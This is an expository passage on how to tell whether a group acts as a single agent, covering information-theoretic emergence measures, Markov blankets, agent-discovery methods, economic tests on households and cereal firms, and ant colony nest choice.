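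But a record of a planner's orders would have the same effect. If each robot fails to carry out its order as often as it would misread the beacon, the statistics are identical. An observer can learn from them that some third variable accounts for the coordination, but not whether that variable is the beacon or a planner's decision. To find out, the observer has to intervene, for example by holding one robot still.

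Short records also exaggerate mutual information. Two robots that each toss a fair coin share no information, but over ten rounds they appear to share about 0.09 bits on average, because the tosses rarely come out balanced. An observer can estimate this error by shuffling the order of one robot's tosses many times and recalculating the mutual information each time.

### Information that only the combination carries

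Mutual information between two members misses any relationship that appears only when they are considered together with other variables. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever two switches are in different positions, and each switch is set up or down independently with equal probability. An observer who sees only one switch gets 0 bits of information about whether the alarm is sounding, but an observer who sees both gets 1 bit, which is enough to know. Information that variables provide together but not separately is called *synergy*.

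*Partial information decomposition* divides the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Two thermometers in the same room carry mostly redundant information about its temperature, because either one alone would be enough. If one is indoors and the other outdoors, each carries some unique information about the weather and the heating.

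An observer can measure how much information X₁, X₂ and the two together give about Y. These three quantities aren't enough to determine the four unknown parts, so the observer also needs a definition of one part, usually redundancy. Researchers have proposed several definitions, which give different answers. The number of parts also grows quickly, from 18 with three sources to 166 with four and 7,579 with five.

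*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) uses synergy to define emergence. A variable calculated from the members' states, such as the centre of a flock of birds, is emergent if it predicts something about the group's future that no single member's state predicts on its own. The paper proves that a system has at least one such variable exactly when its members carry synergistic information about their joint future.

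To avoid calculating all the parts, they propose a practical criterion for a particular group variable V:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − [I(member 1 now; V later) + I(member 2 now; V later) + …]

Ψ is the mutual information between a group variable V and its own future, minus the sum of the mutual informations between each member and V's future. If Ψ is positive, V is emergent under any definition of synergy that meets a few basic conditions. For a group of ten, an observer has to estimate only 11 mutual informations, one for V and one for each member.

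Rosas and colleagues call this *causal* emergence, but when the data are purely observational, they use "causal" in Clive Granger's sense, in which one thing causes another if it helps predict it. A positive Ψ could therefore result from a common cause outside the group.

### A pair with synergy and no goal

*Reconciling emergences* includes an example about parity, meaning whether a total is odd or even. With two members, parity depends only on whether their choices match. Suppose two new robots choose between A and B, and they stay matched or mismatched from one round to the next with a probability of 0.9. Their choices are otherwise random.

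| This round | Next: both at A | Next: both at B | Next: 1 at A, 2 at B | Next: 1 at B, 2 at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same site | 45% | 45% | 5% | 5% |
| Different sites | 5% | 5% | 45% | 45% |

Watched alone, each robot looks like a series of fair coin tosses. Knowing that robot 1 is at A leaves a 50% chance that the robots match now, and so a 50% chance that they will match in the next round. Each robot alone therefore gives 0 bits of information about future matching. Knowing whether they match now changes that chance to 90% or 10%. This leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, so the pair gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information. Ψ is 0.53 − 0 − 0 = 0.53 bits.

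Knowing both robots' current choices doesn't help predict where either one will go next. Only the relation between their choices persists. Rosas and colleagues call this kind of variable "a sort of statistical ghost".

This system has synergy but no goal. In the long run, its robots cover both sites in half of all rounds, as would two robots that chose by tossing coins. A simple switch that stored whether the last two choices matched could produce the whole pattern, and the pattern does not depend on what visiting a site achieves.

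The original pair of robots covers both sites in 90% of rounds, but whether it covers them in one round doesn't help predict whether it will in later rounds, so Ψ is 0. If a planner controls the pair, the criterion makes the opposite error and misses a group that has a goal.

### Scores that mislead

Tightly coordinated groups can have a low Ψ. Suppose ten members all display the same signal, which has a 0.9 probability of staying the same from one round to the next. The signal gives 0.53 bits of information about its own future, but so does each member, and the formula subtracts this same information ten times. Ψ is therefore 0.53 − 10 × 0.53, or about −4.8 bits. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and treat a negative Ψ as inconclusive.

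Totals and averages can cause the reverse error. Suppose someone tosses two coins onto separate tables and leaves them there. The number of heads has an entropy of 1.5 bits and never changes, so its current value provides 1.5 bits of information about its later value. Each coin alone provides 0.5 bits about the later total. Ψ is therefore 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits, although the coins are independent. An observer who uses a total as the group variable should also calculate Ψ with the members recorded separately, to see how much of the score comes from adding them up. This matters for AI agents because *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* applies the criterion to a sum of agents' guesses.

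Rosas and colleagues tested the criterion on two standard examples of emergence. One is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Some patterns of cells, called particles, keep their shape, and some of these move across the grid. The researchers repeatedly aimed two particles at each other on a 15-by-15 grid and ran the rule for 1,000 steps. Their group variable recorded which types of particle were present. Ψ was 0.58 bits, so the types present at the start predicted those at the end better than the 225 individual cells did. This is a good reason to describe the grid in terms of particles, although particles don't pursue goals.

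Their other example was a simulated flock of ten birds that fly towards the flock's centre, align with their neighbours and avoid the bird closest to them. The group variable was the position of the flock's centre. When the birds didn't avoid one another, they circled steadily and the centre could be predicted well from any one bird, so Ψ was negative. When they avoided one another strongly, the flock broke up and its centre became hard to predict. Ψ was positive only at intermediate levels of avoidance, where flocks formed and dissolved. The centre is an average of the birds' positions, so some of this score may have the same source as the score for the coins.

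They also analysed recordings from 64 electrodes on the brain of a macaque reaching for objects. They trained a program to estimate the position of the monkey's wrist from all the electrodes, and used the estimate as the group variable. Ψ was about 1.28 over 8 milliseconds and stayed positive up to about 0.2 seconds. The criterion gives a positive result for both the monkey, which has goals, and the particles, which don't, so it can't distinguish them.

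### Earlier measures and their cost

The choice of a flock's centre comes from Anil Seth, one of Rosas's co-authors, who proposed a measure of emergence in 2010. By this measure, a group variable is emergent if the members' past behaviour helps predict it and its own past improves the prediction further. The measure also picked out the intermediate range of avoidance. To calculate it, an observer has to fit a statistical model that includes every member's past. With ten birds, two coordinates each and five past time steps, the model has 100 predictors and needs far more than 100 observations to give reliable results.

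Aleš Kubík took a different approach in 2003, using formal grammars, which are sets of rules for generating strings of symbols. He compared everything the members can produce while acting together with what an observer gets by combining what they produce separately. He counted as emergent anything that appears only when the members act together. Claudia Szabo and Yong Meng Teo later extended this approach to systems with several types of agent.

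Comparing sets of possible states requires listing the states, though it doesn't require probabilities. Ten agents with ten possible states each have 10 billion joint states. A team of language models has far more, since every message could be different. The comparison also depends heavily on how the observer describes the agents when they are alone. A blockage between two robots in a corridor counts as emergent only if, in that description, neither robot could get stuck by itself.

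### Where an individual ends

All these measures start with a list of members. In *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues wanted to find individuals without such a list, so that visitors to another planet could recognise living things there without knowing what to expect. They define an individual as a collection of processes that carries information from its past into its future. Individuality comes in degrees, and individuals can contain other individuals, as an ant colony contains ants.

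Suppose an observer divides the world into a system S and its surroundings E, and writes S′ for the system's next state. The revised version of *The information theory of individuality*, published in 2020, defines three measures:

- *Organismal individuality* is I(S′; S), which is how well the system predicts its own next state.
- *Colonial individuality* is I(S′; S | E), which is how much the system adds to that prediction for someone who already knows its surroundings.
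- *Environmental determination* is I(S′; E | S), which is how much the surroundings add for someone who already knows the system.

A two-state system shows how they differ. Suppose the surroundings change at random, like a fair coin tossed every round.

| What determines the system's next state | Organismal | Colonial | Environmental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own current state | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
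| The current state of its surroundings | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Whether it currently matches its surroundings | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The last row also shows synergy, but between a system and its surroundings. Krakauer and colleagues associate colonial individuality with organisms such as microbes, which they think depend on continual interaction with their environment. In 2014, they had proposed identifying colonies by subtracting the colonial measure in this table from the organismal one. That formula gives the system in the last row the lowest score of the three, −1 bit, whereas the 2020 measure ties it for the highest, so an observer would look for different things depending on which version they used.

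A passive object can also score well. Suppose the surroundings have a 0.9 probability of staying the same at each step, and the system is a gauge that displays their previous state. The gauge's current reading then carries 0.53 bits of information about its next one, so it has considerable organismal individuality. Its colonial individuality is 0, which is more sensible. A rock that never changes scores 0 on both measures, because it has only one possible state and so carries no information.

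Krakauer and colleagues suggest finding a boundary by starting with a small system and adding variables. If adding a variable makes the system's future easier to predict from its own state, and reduces the influence of its surroundings, the variable probably belongs inside. Adding the motor system to a description of an animal should have these effects, but adding a second animal's legs shouldn't.

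They concede in the 2020 version that neither measure of individuality falls when the system grows, so an observer who kept adding variables would have no reason to stop before including the whole world. They suggest penalizing larger systems but don't specify the penalty, and they leave an algorithm for future work.

*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies their idea to groups of species in simulated ecosystems. It counts a group as an individual if the group predicts its own future better than any of its parts and adding anything makes the prediction worse. This is possible only if the score penalises size, most obviously by dividing the information by the system's entropy.

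Dividing by entropy solves only part of the problem. Suppose a member keeps its state with a probability of 0.9 each round, so that its current state predicts 53% of the entropy of its next state. Adding a coin that someone tosses every round lowers the share to 27%, and the observer rightly leaves the coin out. Adding a coin that lies untouched on another table raises the share from 53% to 77%, so the observer would conclude that the member and the coin belong together, although neither affects the other.

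Low environmental influence isn't a reliable sign of agency either. *Community First Theory* objects that a system can achieve it just by being isolated, while a genuine agent stays involved with its surroundings. For example, a company that ignored its customers would do better on a test of independence than a successful company that responded to them.

### Blankets inside blankets

A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. Suppose a sensor reports whether it is raining and is right 90% of the time. A memory chip inside the machine stores the sensor's reading and is also right 90% of the time. The chip and the rain share about 0.32 bits of information. But someone who knows the sensor's reading learns nothing more about the chip by looking out of the window, so the sensor is part of a blanket around the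 chip.

The blanket consists of *sensory states*, through which the outside affects the inside, and *active states*, through which the inside affects the outside. For a robot, these might be its camera's readings and the commands to its wheels. One can test a proposed blanket using mutual information, since I(inside; outside | blanket) should be 0.

Markov blankets come from statistics, but the neuroscientist Karl Friston gave them a larger role in his *free energy principle*. According to this principle, any system with a stable blanket can be described as keeping its sensory states unsurprising under a model of how its surroundings produce them. Active inference, the theory that Kulveit considers promising for groups, applies the principle to perception and action.

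Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, extend the idea to nested systems. Systems with blankets can assemble into a larger system with its own blanket, as cells form an organ and organs form a body. If two robots are linked by radio, each robot's blanket includes its radio, but the pair's blanket includes only the cameras and wheels that connect it to the rest of the world, because the radio link is inside the pair. If the principle is right, the pair is an agent in the same sense as each robot. Kulveit is looking for this kind of theory.

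### Fitting one agent to a group's behaviour

Researchers rarely work out what model such a larger agent would have. *Spin glass systems as collective active inference* (2022) does so mathematically for a physical system of many small magnets that influence one another. If each magnet is a particular kind of active inference agent, the whole collection performs a known form of statistical inference. But simple changes to the agents or their interactions break this equivalence, so the result gives little reason to expect a typical group to behave the same way.

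In *As One and Many*, Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) use a more general method from research on human behaviour. They record what a group observes and does, then estimate the parameters of a single agent that would behave in the same way.

Their simulated groups chose repeatedly among three slot machines, one of which paid out 80% of the time and the others 20%. A sensory agent passed each result to 4, 8, 16 or 100 internal agents, each of which voted for a machine. An active agent then chose a machine with a probability equal to its share of the votes. A parameter α, like β in inverse planning, measured how reliably an agent picked the option it considered best. The researchers knew α for every internal agent and estimated it for the group as a whole.

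| Arrangement | Estimated α for the group |
|---|---|
| Identical internal agents | The same as each agent's |
| Agents with different values of α | Close to their average, but rising more slowly |
| The machine with the most votes always wins | Much higher, especially in large groups |
| Agents that prefer different outcomes | Much lower |

The result for identical agents follows from the voting rule. If each agent picks the best machine 60% of the time, about 60% of the votes go to that machine, and the group picks it 60% of the time. If the machine with the most votes always wins instead, a hundred such agents will pick the best one almost every time, so the group is far more consistent than any of its members.

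The low estimate for agents with conflicting preferences is ambiguous, because careful agents that want different outcomes look from outside like one careless agent. The estimates also became unreliable when α was above 1, because behaviour was already so consistent that raising α further made no visible difference.

Waade and colleagues placed the sensory and active agents by hand, so they didn't have to find a boundary. They also fitted only one type of model. Their method measures what kind of agent a group would be if it were an agent. Testing whether it is an agent would mean comparing that model with others, such as a model of separate agents that vote for their own reasons. They note that a group needn't have a suitable model of its environment, and a group that formed by accident may have none.

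*Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (2026) goes further by proposing a model for a school of fish as a whole. The model produces a belief about which way the water gets darker, and the hypothesis is that the school forms this belief through its collective movement. This specific model is easier to prove wrong than the general claim that a school has a blanket.

### Are blankets in the world or in the model?

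A statistician can draw a Markov blanket around any variable in a model, including tomorrow's rainfall. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) therefore distinguishes between "Pearl blankets" and "Friston blankets". Pearl blankets, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, are tools for reasoning about a model. Friston blankets are supposed to be real boundaries between agents and their environments. The paper argues that the mathematics of Pearl blankets can't by itself establish that Friston blankets exist.

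Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that drawing conclusions about reality from a modelling tool is dangerous, but reply that a sharp distinction between the two interpretations of Markov blankets neglects the continuum between them. Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, also discusses the distinction critically. If a blanket is only a useful tool, however, it can't establish whether a group really is an agent.

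*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) adds that flexible definitions of blankets blur the difference between observing a system and intervening on it. An agent must know where it ends to predict the effects of its own actions. The commentary concludes that where the blanket lies depends on the observer.

Other critics doubt the mathematics. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) examines a six-step argument that the inside of a blanket encodes beliefs about the outside, and finds that three of the steps don't hold in general. It exempts later versions of the theory, which ascribe these beliefs to the most likely internal states given the blanket rather than to the internal states themselves. Finding a boundary around a group therefore doesn't by itself show that the group has beliefs about what lies outside it.

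*Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) tests the assumption that a blanket arises whenever the inside and outside of a system are not directly connected. It uses two standard models of systems that are not in equilibrium, as all living things are not, and finds that blankets are difficult to obtain.

In reply, *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) accepts that blankets are rare in small systems but argues that they are ubiquitous in large ones. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites proofs that the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows. The proofs are for "soft" blankets, which let some information through.

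The reply saves the theory but makes blankets less useful as evidence. If nearly every large system has a blanket, an observer who finds one around a group of agents learns almost nothing about whether the group is itself an agent. A soft blanket is informative only if it is tighter than the blankets around other collections of the same size, so the observer would have to check those too.

### Boundaries that move

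Agents move, and groups gain and lose members. One argument against Markov blankets starts from a model with a variable for each place at each time. An agent that walks left or right depending on what it sees will occupy different places in different cases, so no fixed set of these variables can surround it in every case without also including things that aren't part of it. The observer could instead use a variable for the agent itself, wherever it is, but that assumes the observer has already identified the agent.

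The AI safety researcher who posted this argument later withdrew it, after another researcher pointed out that the blanket's variables needn't be in the physical model itself but can be calculated from the variables that are. For example, "the temperature of the agent's skin" can be calculated even though the skin keeps moving. Using that temperature as a variable doesn't reveal where the agent is.

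Some of the difficulty remains despite the withdrawal. An observer still has to find the right calculation among all the possible ones. If the new variables don't correspond to parts of a causal model, it may no longer be clear which are the agent's inputs and which are its outputs. The calculation would also have to track employees as they join and leave a company, or copies that someone starts and shuts down in a team of AI agents.

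*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) argues that many such objections come from treating blankets as static. Critics had often used flames as a counterexample, since a flame exchanges matter with its surroundings and has no fixed edge. The paper's method lets parts of a system move between the inside, the blanket and the outside over time. But a flame isn't an agent, so a method that can track one finds objects that may not have goals.

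### Looking for agents in unlabelled data

A method called *unsupervised agent discovery* tries to combine these ideas. It starts with a table of numbers recorded over time, with no labels showing which columns belong to the same agent. It aims to find each agent's boundary, then its memory, and finally its goals.

Only the search for boundaries exists as a working program. It has these steps:

1. Discard variables that hardly ever change.
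2. Divide the rest into clusters, putting variables with high mutual information together.
3. Test whether each cluster has a Markov blanket, allowing a small amount of leakage, ε.
4. If the test fails, try again with fewer clusters.
5. Label the variables in each cluster as sensory, active or internal, and everything else as external.

The program's developer tested it on simulated data from simple machines in a shared environment. When the machines interacted or used the same resources, the program quickly merged them into one agent. This could be a flaw or what someone searching for higher-level agents wants, depending on how much interaction triggers the merge.

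Whether a test finds one agent or two depends largely on ε. The two original robots share 0.53 bits, so a test that compared only their choices would count them as two agents with an ε of 0.6 and as one with an ε of 0.1. An observer could report every value at which the robots merge or separate instead of choosing a single value. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) similarly varies a threshold for patterns in simple grid worlds like the Game of Life, and measures individuality by the range of thresholds over which two patterns stay separate.

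The program also merged machines that behaved identically without interacting. It treated solar panels in different places as a single agent because they all responded to the same sunlight. *Individuality from information and intervention* explains why this is hard to avoid. If two objects are exact copies, each completely determines the other, and no measure of the information they contain can tell them apart. The paper therefore adds interventions. An investigator could, for example, shade one panel and see whether the other changes. Copies of a language model that receive the same instructions could likewise look like a single agent.

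The remaining steps are still proposals. To find an agent's memory, an observer would measure how much each internal variable's past value helps predict the agent's next internal state, given the rest of the agent's current state. A variable that changes slowly can also look like memory. To find goals, the observer would apply inverse reinforcement learning to the agent's inputs and outputs, but here again, many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. The developer also proposes estimating whether one agent's memory predicts another's actions, which would suggest that the first agent models the second.

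Even finding boundaries takes a lot of data, because the program misclassifies variables that change only rarely. A group that learned something halfway through the recording would look like a mixture of its old and new behaviour. Any common cause missing from the table could also shift the boundaries. For AI agents, likely common causes include a shared model, shared instructions and a human operator who is not recorded in the log.

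## Tests on households, firms and animal groups

An investigator knows beforehand who belongs to a household, firm or ant colony, because a couple shares an address, a firm has a payroll, and a colony lives in one nest. The investigator can therefore test whether the members together choose as one decision-maker would, without first searching for the group's boundary, and usually has many choices to examine.

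### Revealed preference

Economists can't observe a buyer's preferences directly, but they can often see which alternatives she turned down. If she buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much as the second. A *revealed preference* test checks whether the preferences revealed by a series of such choices are consistent with each other.

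Suppose a household buys only food and clothes, and the prices change between January and June.

| Month | Price of food | Price of clothes | Household buys | Cost | Cost of the other month's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $2 | $1 | 4 food, 1 clothes | $9 | $6 |
| June | $1 | $2 | 1 food, 4 clothes | $9 | $6 |

In January, the household could have bought June's bundle and had $3 left to spend on more of both goods. If it prefers more to less, January's bundle must have the higher utility. In June, it could have bought January's bundle and had $3 left, so by the same reasoning June's bundle must have the higher utility. These conclusions contradict each other, so no single stable utility function fits both purchases.

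These bundles could come from two people taking turns to shop. Suppose Alice always spends eight-ninths of the budget on food and Bob always spends eight-ninths on clothes. If Alice shops in January and Bob in June, they buy exactly these bundles, and each person's choices are consistent.

If a household buys bundle x₁ at prices p₁, the purchase reveals a preference for x₁ over any bundle x₂ with p₁·x₂ ≤ p₁·x₁. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite list of purchases fits some utility function that increases with consumption unless a chain of these comparisons leads back to its start and includes a step where the rejected bundle would have cost less than the one bought. A family of three that decided by majority vote could fail this test through a chain of three comparisons, like Condorcet's voters.

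Failing the test doesn't prove that there are several decision-makers. A single person whose tastes changed between January and June could buy the same two bundles.

Passing may be even weaker evidence, because a household with no preferences can pass by chance. Suppose such a household spends a random share of its $9 on food each time. It contradicts itself only if it spends more than two-thirds of the money on food in January and more than two-thirds on clothes in June. The chance of that is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, so the household passes eight times out of nine. With ten purchases at each set of prices, it would pass only about 3% of the time. If income doubles but prices stay the same, no pair of purchases can produce a contradiction, so the investigator needs varied prices as well as many purchases.

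Even a demanding test can't show that people decide together. If two strangers each spend half their money on food and half on clothes, whatever the prices, their combined purchases always look like those of one person with the same habit. The pair therefore passes every revealed preference test.

### Couples in Canada

Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, applied a related test to Canadian household spending data. They estimated how demand responds to prices and checked whether the responses were consistent with each other, as one person's should be, rather than looking for contradictions between individual purchases.

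The condition they tested is called *Slutsky symmetry*. Suppose the price of coffee rises by a cent, and a buyer who is given just enough money to leave her as well off as before buys two grams more tea. If the price of tea rises by a cent instead, with the same kind of compensation, she should buy two grams more coffee. The *Slutsky matrix* is a table of these responses for every pair of goods, and it must be symmetric if the buyer has one stable utility function.

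Single people met this condition, but couples did not. The comparison makes the result much more convincing, because single people would probably have failed too if the survey were unreliable or the statistical model unsuitable.

Browning and Chiappori then tested a weaker condition, which assumes only that couples decide efficiently. This means that they never choose an outcome when another available one would be better for one partner and no worse for the other. Such a couple acts as if it maximised a weighted sum of the partners' utilities:

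μ × Alice's utility + (1 − μ) × Bob's utility

If μ, which measures Alice's influence, never changed, this sum would be a stable utility function and the couple would pass the test for one person. But μ may depend on prices and incomes. For example, Alice may have more say when she earns more.

This gives the couple's Slutsky matrix two parts:

S = Σ + uv′

Σ is symmetric and describes how the couple would respond if influence stayed fixed. In the second part, v lists how much each price shifts influence between the partners, and u lists how much each purchase changes when influence shifts. If a small shift towards Alice adds 3 grams of coffee and removes 2 grams of tea, then any price change that shifts influence must have extra effects on coffee and tea in the ratio 3 to −2. Researchers can test the condition because it restricts the pattern of these extra effects.

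Couples met the weaker condition. On this evidence, a typical couple uses its opportunities efficiently but doesn't have one fixed utility function. An observer could still predict the couple's behaviour as that of a single agent by working out how its goal changes with each partner's influence.

However, failing to find a violation is weaker evidence than finding one, and this test needs data on many goods. For a couple, the condition rules nothing out unless researchers observe at least five goods. Each additional member adds another way for influence to shift and raises the minimum by two, so a group of ten would need 21 goods.

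The earlier *Income and Outcomes* (Browning, Bourguignon and colleagues, 1994) estimated how much of household spending went to each partner in Canadian couples without children. The division, which suggests how much influence each partner had, depended significantly on the partners' relative incomes and ages, and on the couple's wealth. If a couple had one fixed utility function, its spending should depend on how much money it had but not on who earned it. The study assumed that couples' decisions were efficient and did not test this, so it supports only the claim that influence varies.

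Not all households are efficient. The economist Christopher Udry found that farming households in Burkina Faso used less labour and fertiliser on women's plots than on otherwise similar men's plots. If an extra bag of fertiliser does more good on a plot that has had little, the household could have grown more food by moving some fertiliser from the men's plots to the women's. No weighted sum of the partners' utilities would favour growing less food with the same resources.

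Economists may also prefer models with several decision-makers on principle. Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010), in *The Economics of the Family*, mention the argument that treating a household as one agent is not entirely faithful to methodological individualism, the view that explanations should start from individuals. Anyone looking for higher-level agents has to use data to settle whether a household should be modelled as one decision-maker or several.

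### When two decision-makers aren't enough

A model with two people is more flexible, but data can still contradict it. The economists Laurens Cherchye, Bram De Rock and Frederic Vermeulen developed revealed preference tests for households with several members. These tests are *non-parametric*, meaning they assume no particular formula for anyone's utility.

It takes at least three purchases to rule out two decision-makers, because with only two, each person could have made one. Suppose a household makes three shopping trips, buying only food on one, only clothes on another and only books on the third. On each trip, the good it buys costs $3 a unit and the other two cost $1, and the household spends $12 on four units of the expensive good.

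| Trip | Price of food | Price of clothes | Price of books | Household buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 | $1 | $1 | 4 food |
| 2 | $1 | $3 | $1 | 4 clothes |
| 3 | $1 | $1 | $3 | 4 books |

On every trip, the household could have bought both of the other bundles together for $8. Suppose that Alice and Bob have stable preferences, like having more, and decide efficiently. The contradiction then follows in three steps:

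1. Take the trip whose outcome Alice liked least. The couple could have given her what she had after one of the other trips, given Bob what he had after the remaining one, and still had $4 to spend. Alice would have been no worse off. An efficient couple would have passed this up only if Bob preferred what he actually got. The same goes if they swap the two bundles, so Alice's least favourite outcome must be Bob's favourite.
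2. By the same reasoning, Bob's least favourite outcome must be Alice's favourite.
3. On the remaining trip, the couple could have given each partner what they had after their own favourite trip. Both would have been better off, so the couple's choice was not efficient.

No efficient couple with stable preferences could have made these purchases, but three people taking turns could have. An investigator can therefore sometimes show that a group has more than one decision-maker, or more than two. Larger groups require more evidence, because ten members taking turns could make any ten choices.

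### Pricing as one firm or several

Economists studying competition ask whether rival companies set prices separately or as if they had one owner. They can calculate the prices each arrangement would produce and compare them with actual prices.

Suppose two firms sell one cereal each, and every box costs $3 to make. If firm 1 charges p₁ and firm 2 charges p₂, firm 1 sells this many thousand boxes a week:

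q₁ = 12 − 2p₁ + p₂

Firm 2's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped. If each firm maximises its own profit, they reach a Nash equilibrium when both charge $6, so their margin is 50% of the price. A single owner of both would charge $7.50, for a margin of 60%. The owner charges more because some of the customers who stop buying one cereal switch to the other, so it still profits from them.

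An observer who knows these demand formulas and sees prices of $7.50 cannot tell from these alone whether the two cereals have a single price-setter. Two separate firms would also charge $7.50 if each box cost them $5.25 to make, though their margin would be only 30%. The observer therefore has to know the costs or measure the margin another way.

In *Measuring Market Power in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry*, Nevo (1998) used this approach on American breakfast cereals, an industry with a few large manufacturers and high margins. He estimated demand for the different brands and calculated the margins that different ways of setting prices would produce. High margins could come from customers seeing the brands as different and being slow to switch, from each manufacturer owning many brands and so keeping some of the customers who do switch, or from collusion between manufacturers.

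Nevo found that the first two explained most of the observed margins, and concluded that prices were consistent with manufacturers not colluding. This suggests that an observer should model each manufacturer as a single price-setter for all its brands, but shouldn't model the whole industry as one. The method can thus identify the level at which decisions are made, if the demand estimates are right.

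Later work on the same industry reached different conclusions. *The Evolution of Pricing Behavior in the RTE Cereal Industry* (Michel and Weiergraeber, 2018) and *The Evolution of Pricing Behavior in the U.S. RTE Cereal Industry* (Michel, Paz y Miño and Weiergraeber, 2023) are drafts from one project. Both use rivals' promotions to address the problem of unknown costs. When a rival cuts its price, a firm that coordinates with it should respond differently from a firm that doesn't, but the promotion doesn't directly affect the firm's own production costs. The firm's response also depends on how similar the products are, which gives the researchers more variation to use.

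Both drafts find strong evidence that manufacturers partly coordinated their prices at the start of the period. They disagree about what happened after a merger in 1993:

| Draft | After the merger | Later |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Coordination became stronger. Median margins went from 20.8% to 38.1% above the level for separate firms | Coordination broke down completely |
| 2023 | Pricing became more competitive, and on average matched separate firms | Pricing became more aggressive still, with median wholesale margins below 5% |

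The drafts share two authors and use the same kind of evidence from the same industry. If five years of further work can reverse the estimated effect of a merger, an investigator should be cautious about a single estimate of whether firms act as one. As with the German petrol stations, the investigator also can't tell from prices whether the sellers agreed to keep them high or each learned separately to do so.

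### Ant colonies and decoys

Economists mostly have to work with historical prices, whereas biologists can choose the options a colony faces, move it to a new laboratory nest and repeat the experiment.

One common test of consistency adds a *decoy*, an option that is clearly worse than one of the existing ones. Suppose someone is torn between a cheap flat far from work and an expensive flat nearby. A third flat that is nearby but even more expensive shouldn't affect her choice between the first two, but it often does, because it makes the second look good by comparison. Honeybees and hummingbirds make the same mistake when choosing between sources of nectar.

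Edwards and Pratt (2009), in *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, tried this on *Temnothorax curvispinosus*, an ant whose colonies of 50 to 200 members can live inside a nutshell. If something destroys their nest, scouts search for a new one. Once enough of them have gathered at a site, they start carrying the rest of the colony there.

Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes an experiment in which researchers offered 26 ant colonies a choice of two artificial nests. Nest A was dark inside, which the ants like, but its entrance was large and hard to defend. Nest B had a small entrance but was bright. The colonies divided about equally between them. The researchers then added decoys, such as a nest like B but even brighter. The decoys did not affect the colonies' choices.

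With 26 colonies, this is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. If each colony had been equally likely to choose either nest, the share choosing nest B would typically have differed from half by about 10 percentage points.

Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, tested both isolated ants and whole colonies. Adding a decoy changed the preferences of isolated ants but not those of colonies, so the colonies were not consistent simply because each ant was. This is the reverse of Condorcet's paradox, in which consistent voters form an inconsistent group.

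Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, found that colonies did better than single ants when two options were hard to tell apart, but worse when the task was easy. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* describes a difference in speed as well. A single ant takes longer to move when two nests are similar than when they are different, whereas a colony takes less time.

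Because of these differences, some predictions are true of colonies but not of single ants. An observer who knew only how a single ant behaves, and assumed that a colony behaves the same way, would get both the decoys and the timing wrong.

A colony's preferences can also change with experience. Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds* describes an experiment in which 26 colonies had to choose between nests that differed only in entrance size. When they later chose between a small entrance and a dark interior, 17 took the small entrance, compared with 10 before this experience. An observer who combined the choices from before and after would find contradictions, even if the colonies were consistent at each stage.

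The same problem arises with single animals. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* points out that an option's value depends on the animal's state as well as on the option itself. A hungry bird and a well-fed one can reasonably choose differently. Before concluding that a group has no stable goal, an investigator should check whether its circumstances changed between choices. For example, a colony that has just lost half its workers may want a different nest.

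### Consistent choices without a comparison

Edwards and Pratt's colonies may have ignored the decoy because most ants saw too few nests to make a misleading comparison. A single ant typically knows of only one option. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* describes a mechanism that needs no comparison, in which each ant inspects a nest and either accepts it and recruits others, or rejects it and keeps looking.

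A rule like this can resist decoys. Suppose ants visit nests A and B at random and have a 50% chance of accepting either nest on each visit. The ants that settle divide equally between the two. If we add a decoy that ants accept only 10% of the time, about 9% of ants settle in the decoy and about 45% in each of the others, so A and B are still equally popular. If ants instead compared B with the decoy and became more willing to accept B, the balance would shift towards B.

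*How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* says that ants can compare nests, but that a threshold model reproduces the colony's decisions without assuming that they do. Honeybees seem to work similarly. They visit a good food source more persistently and recruit to it more energetically, so more bees end up there even though individual bees don't compare sources or each other's dances.

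In the threshold model, no ant stores the colony's preference for one nest over another, but each ant has a standard for what makes a good nest. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, choosing the better nest without comparing the options is an emergent capability, but wanting a good nest isn't an emergent goal.

Recruitment adds a complication, because ants that have accepted a nest bring others, who may recruit in turn. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) models this kind of process for groups in general. Individuals in the model are more likely to join an option if it is good and if many others have already joined it, and they leave at a constant rate, but the model does not include a group goal.

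The result depends on the strength of the feedback. When feedback is weak, the group always settles into the same division, with slightly more individuals choosing the best option than any other. In one case, 36% chose the best of three options and 32% chose each of the others. When feedback is stronger, the group commits heavily to one option, which can be the best one or a worse one that happened to attract early support.

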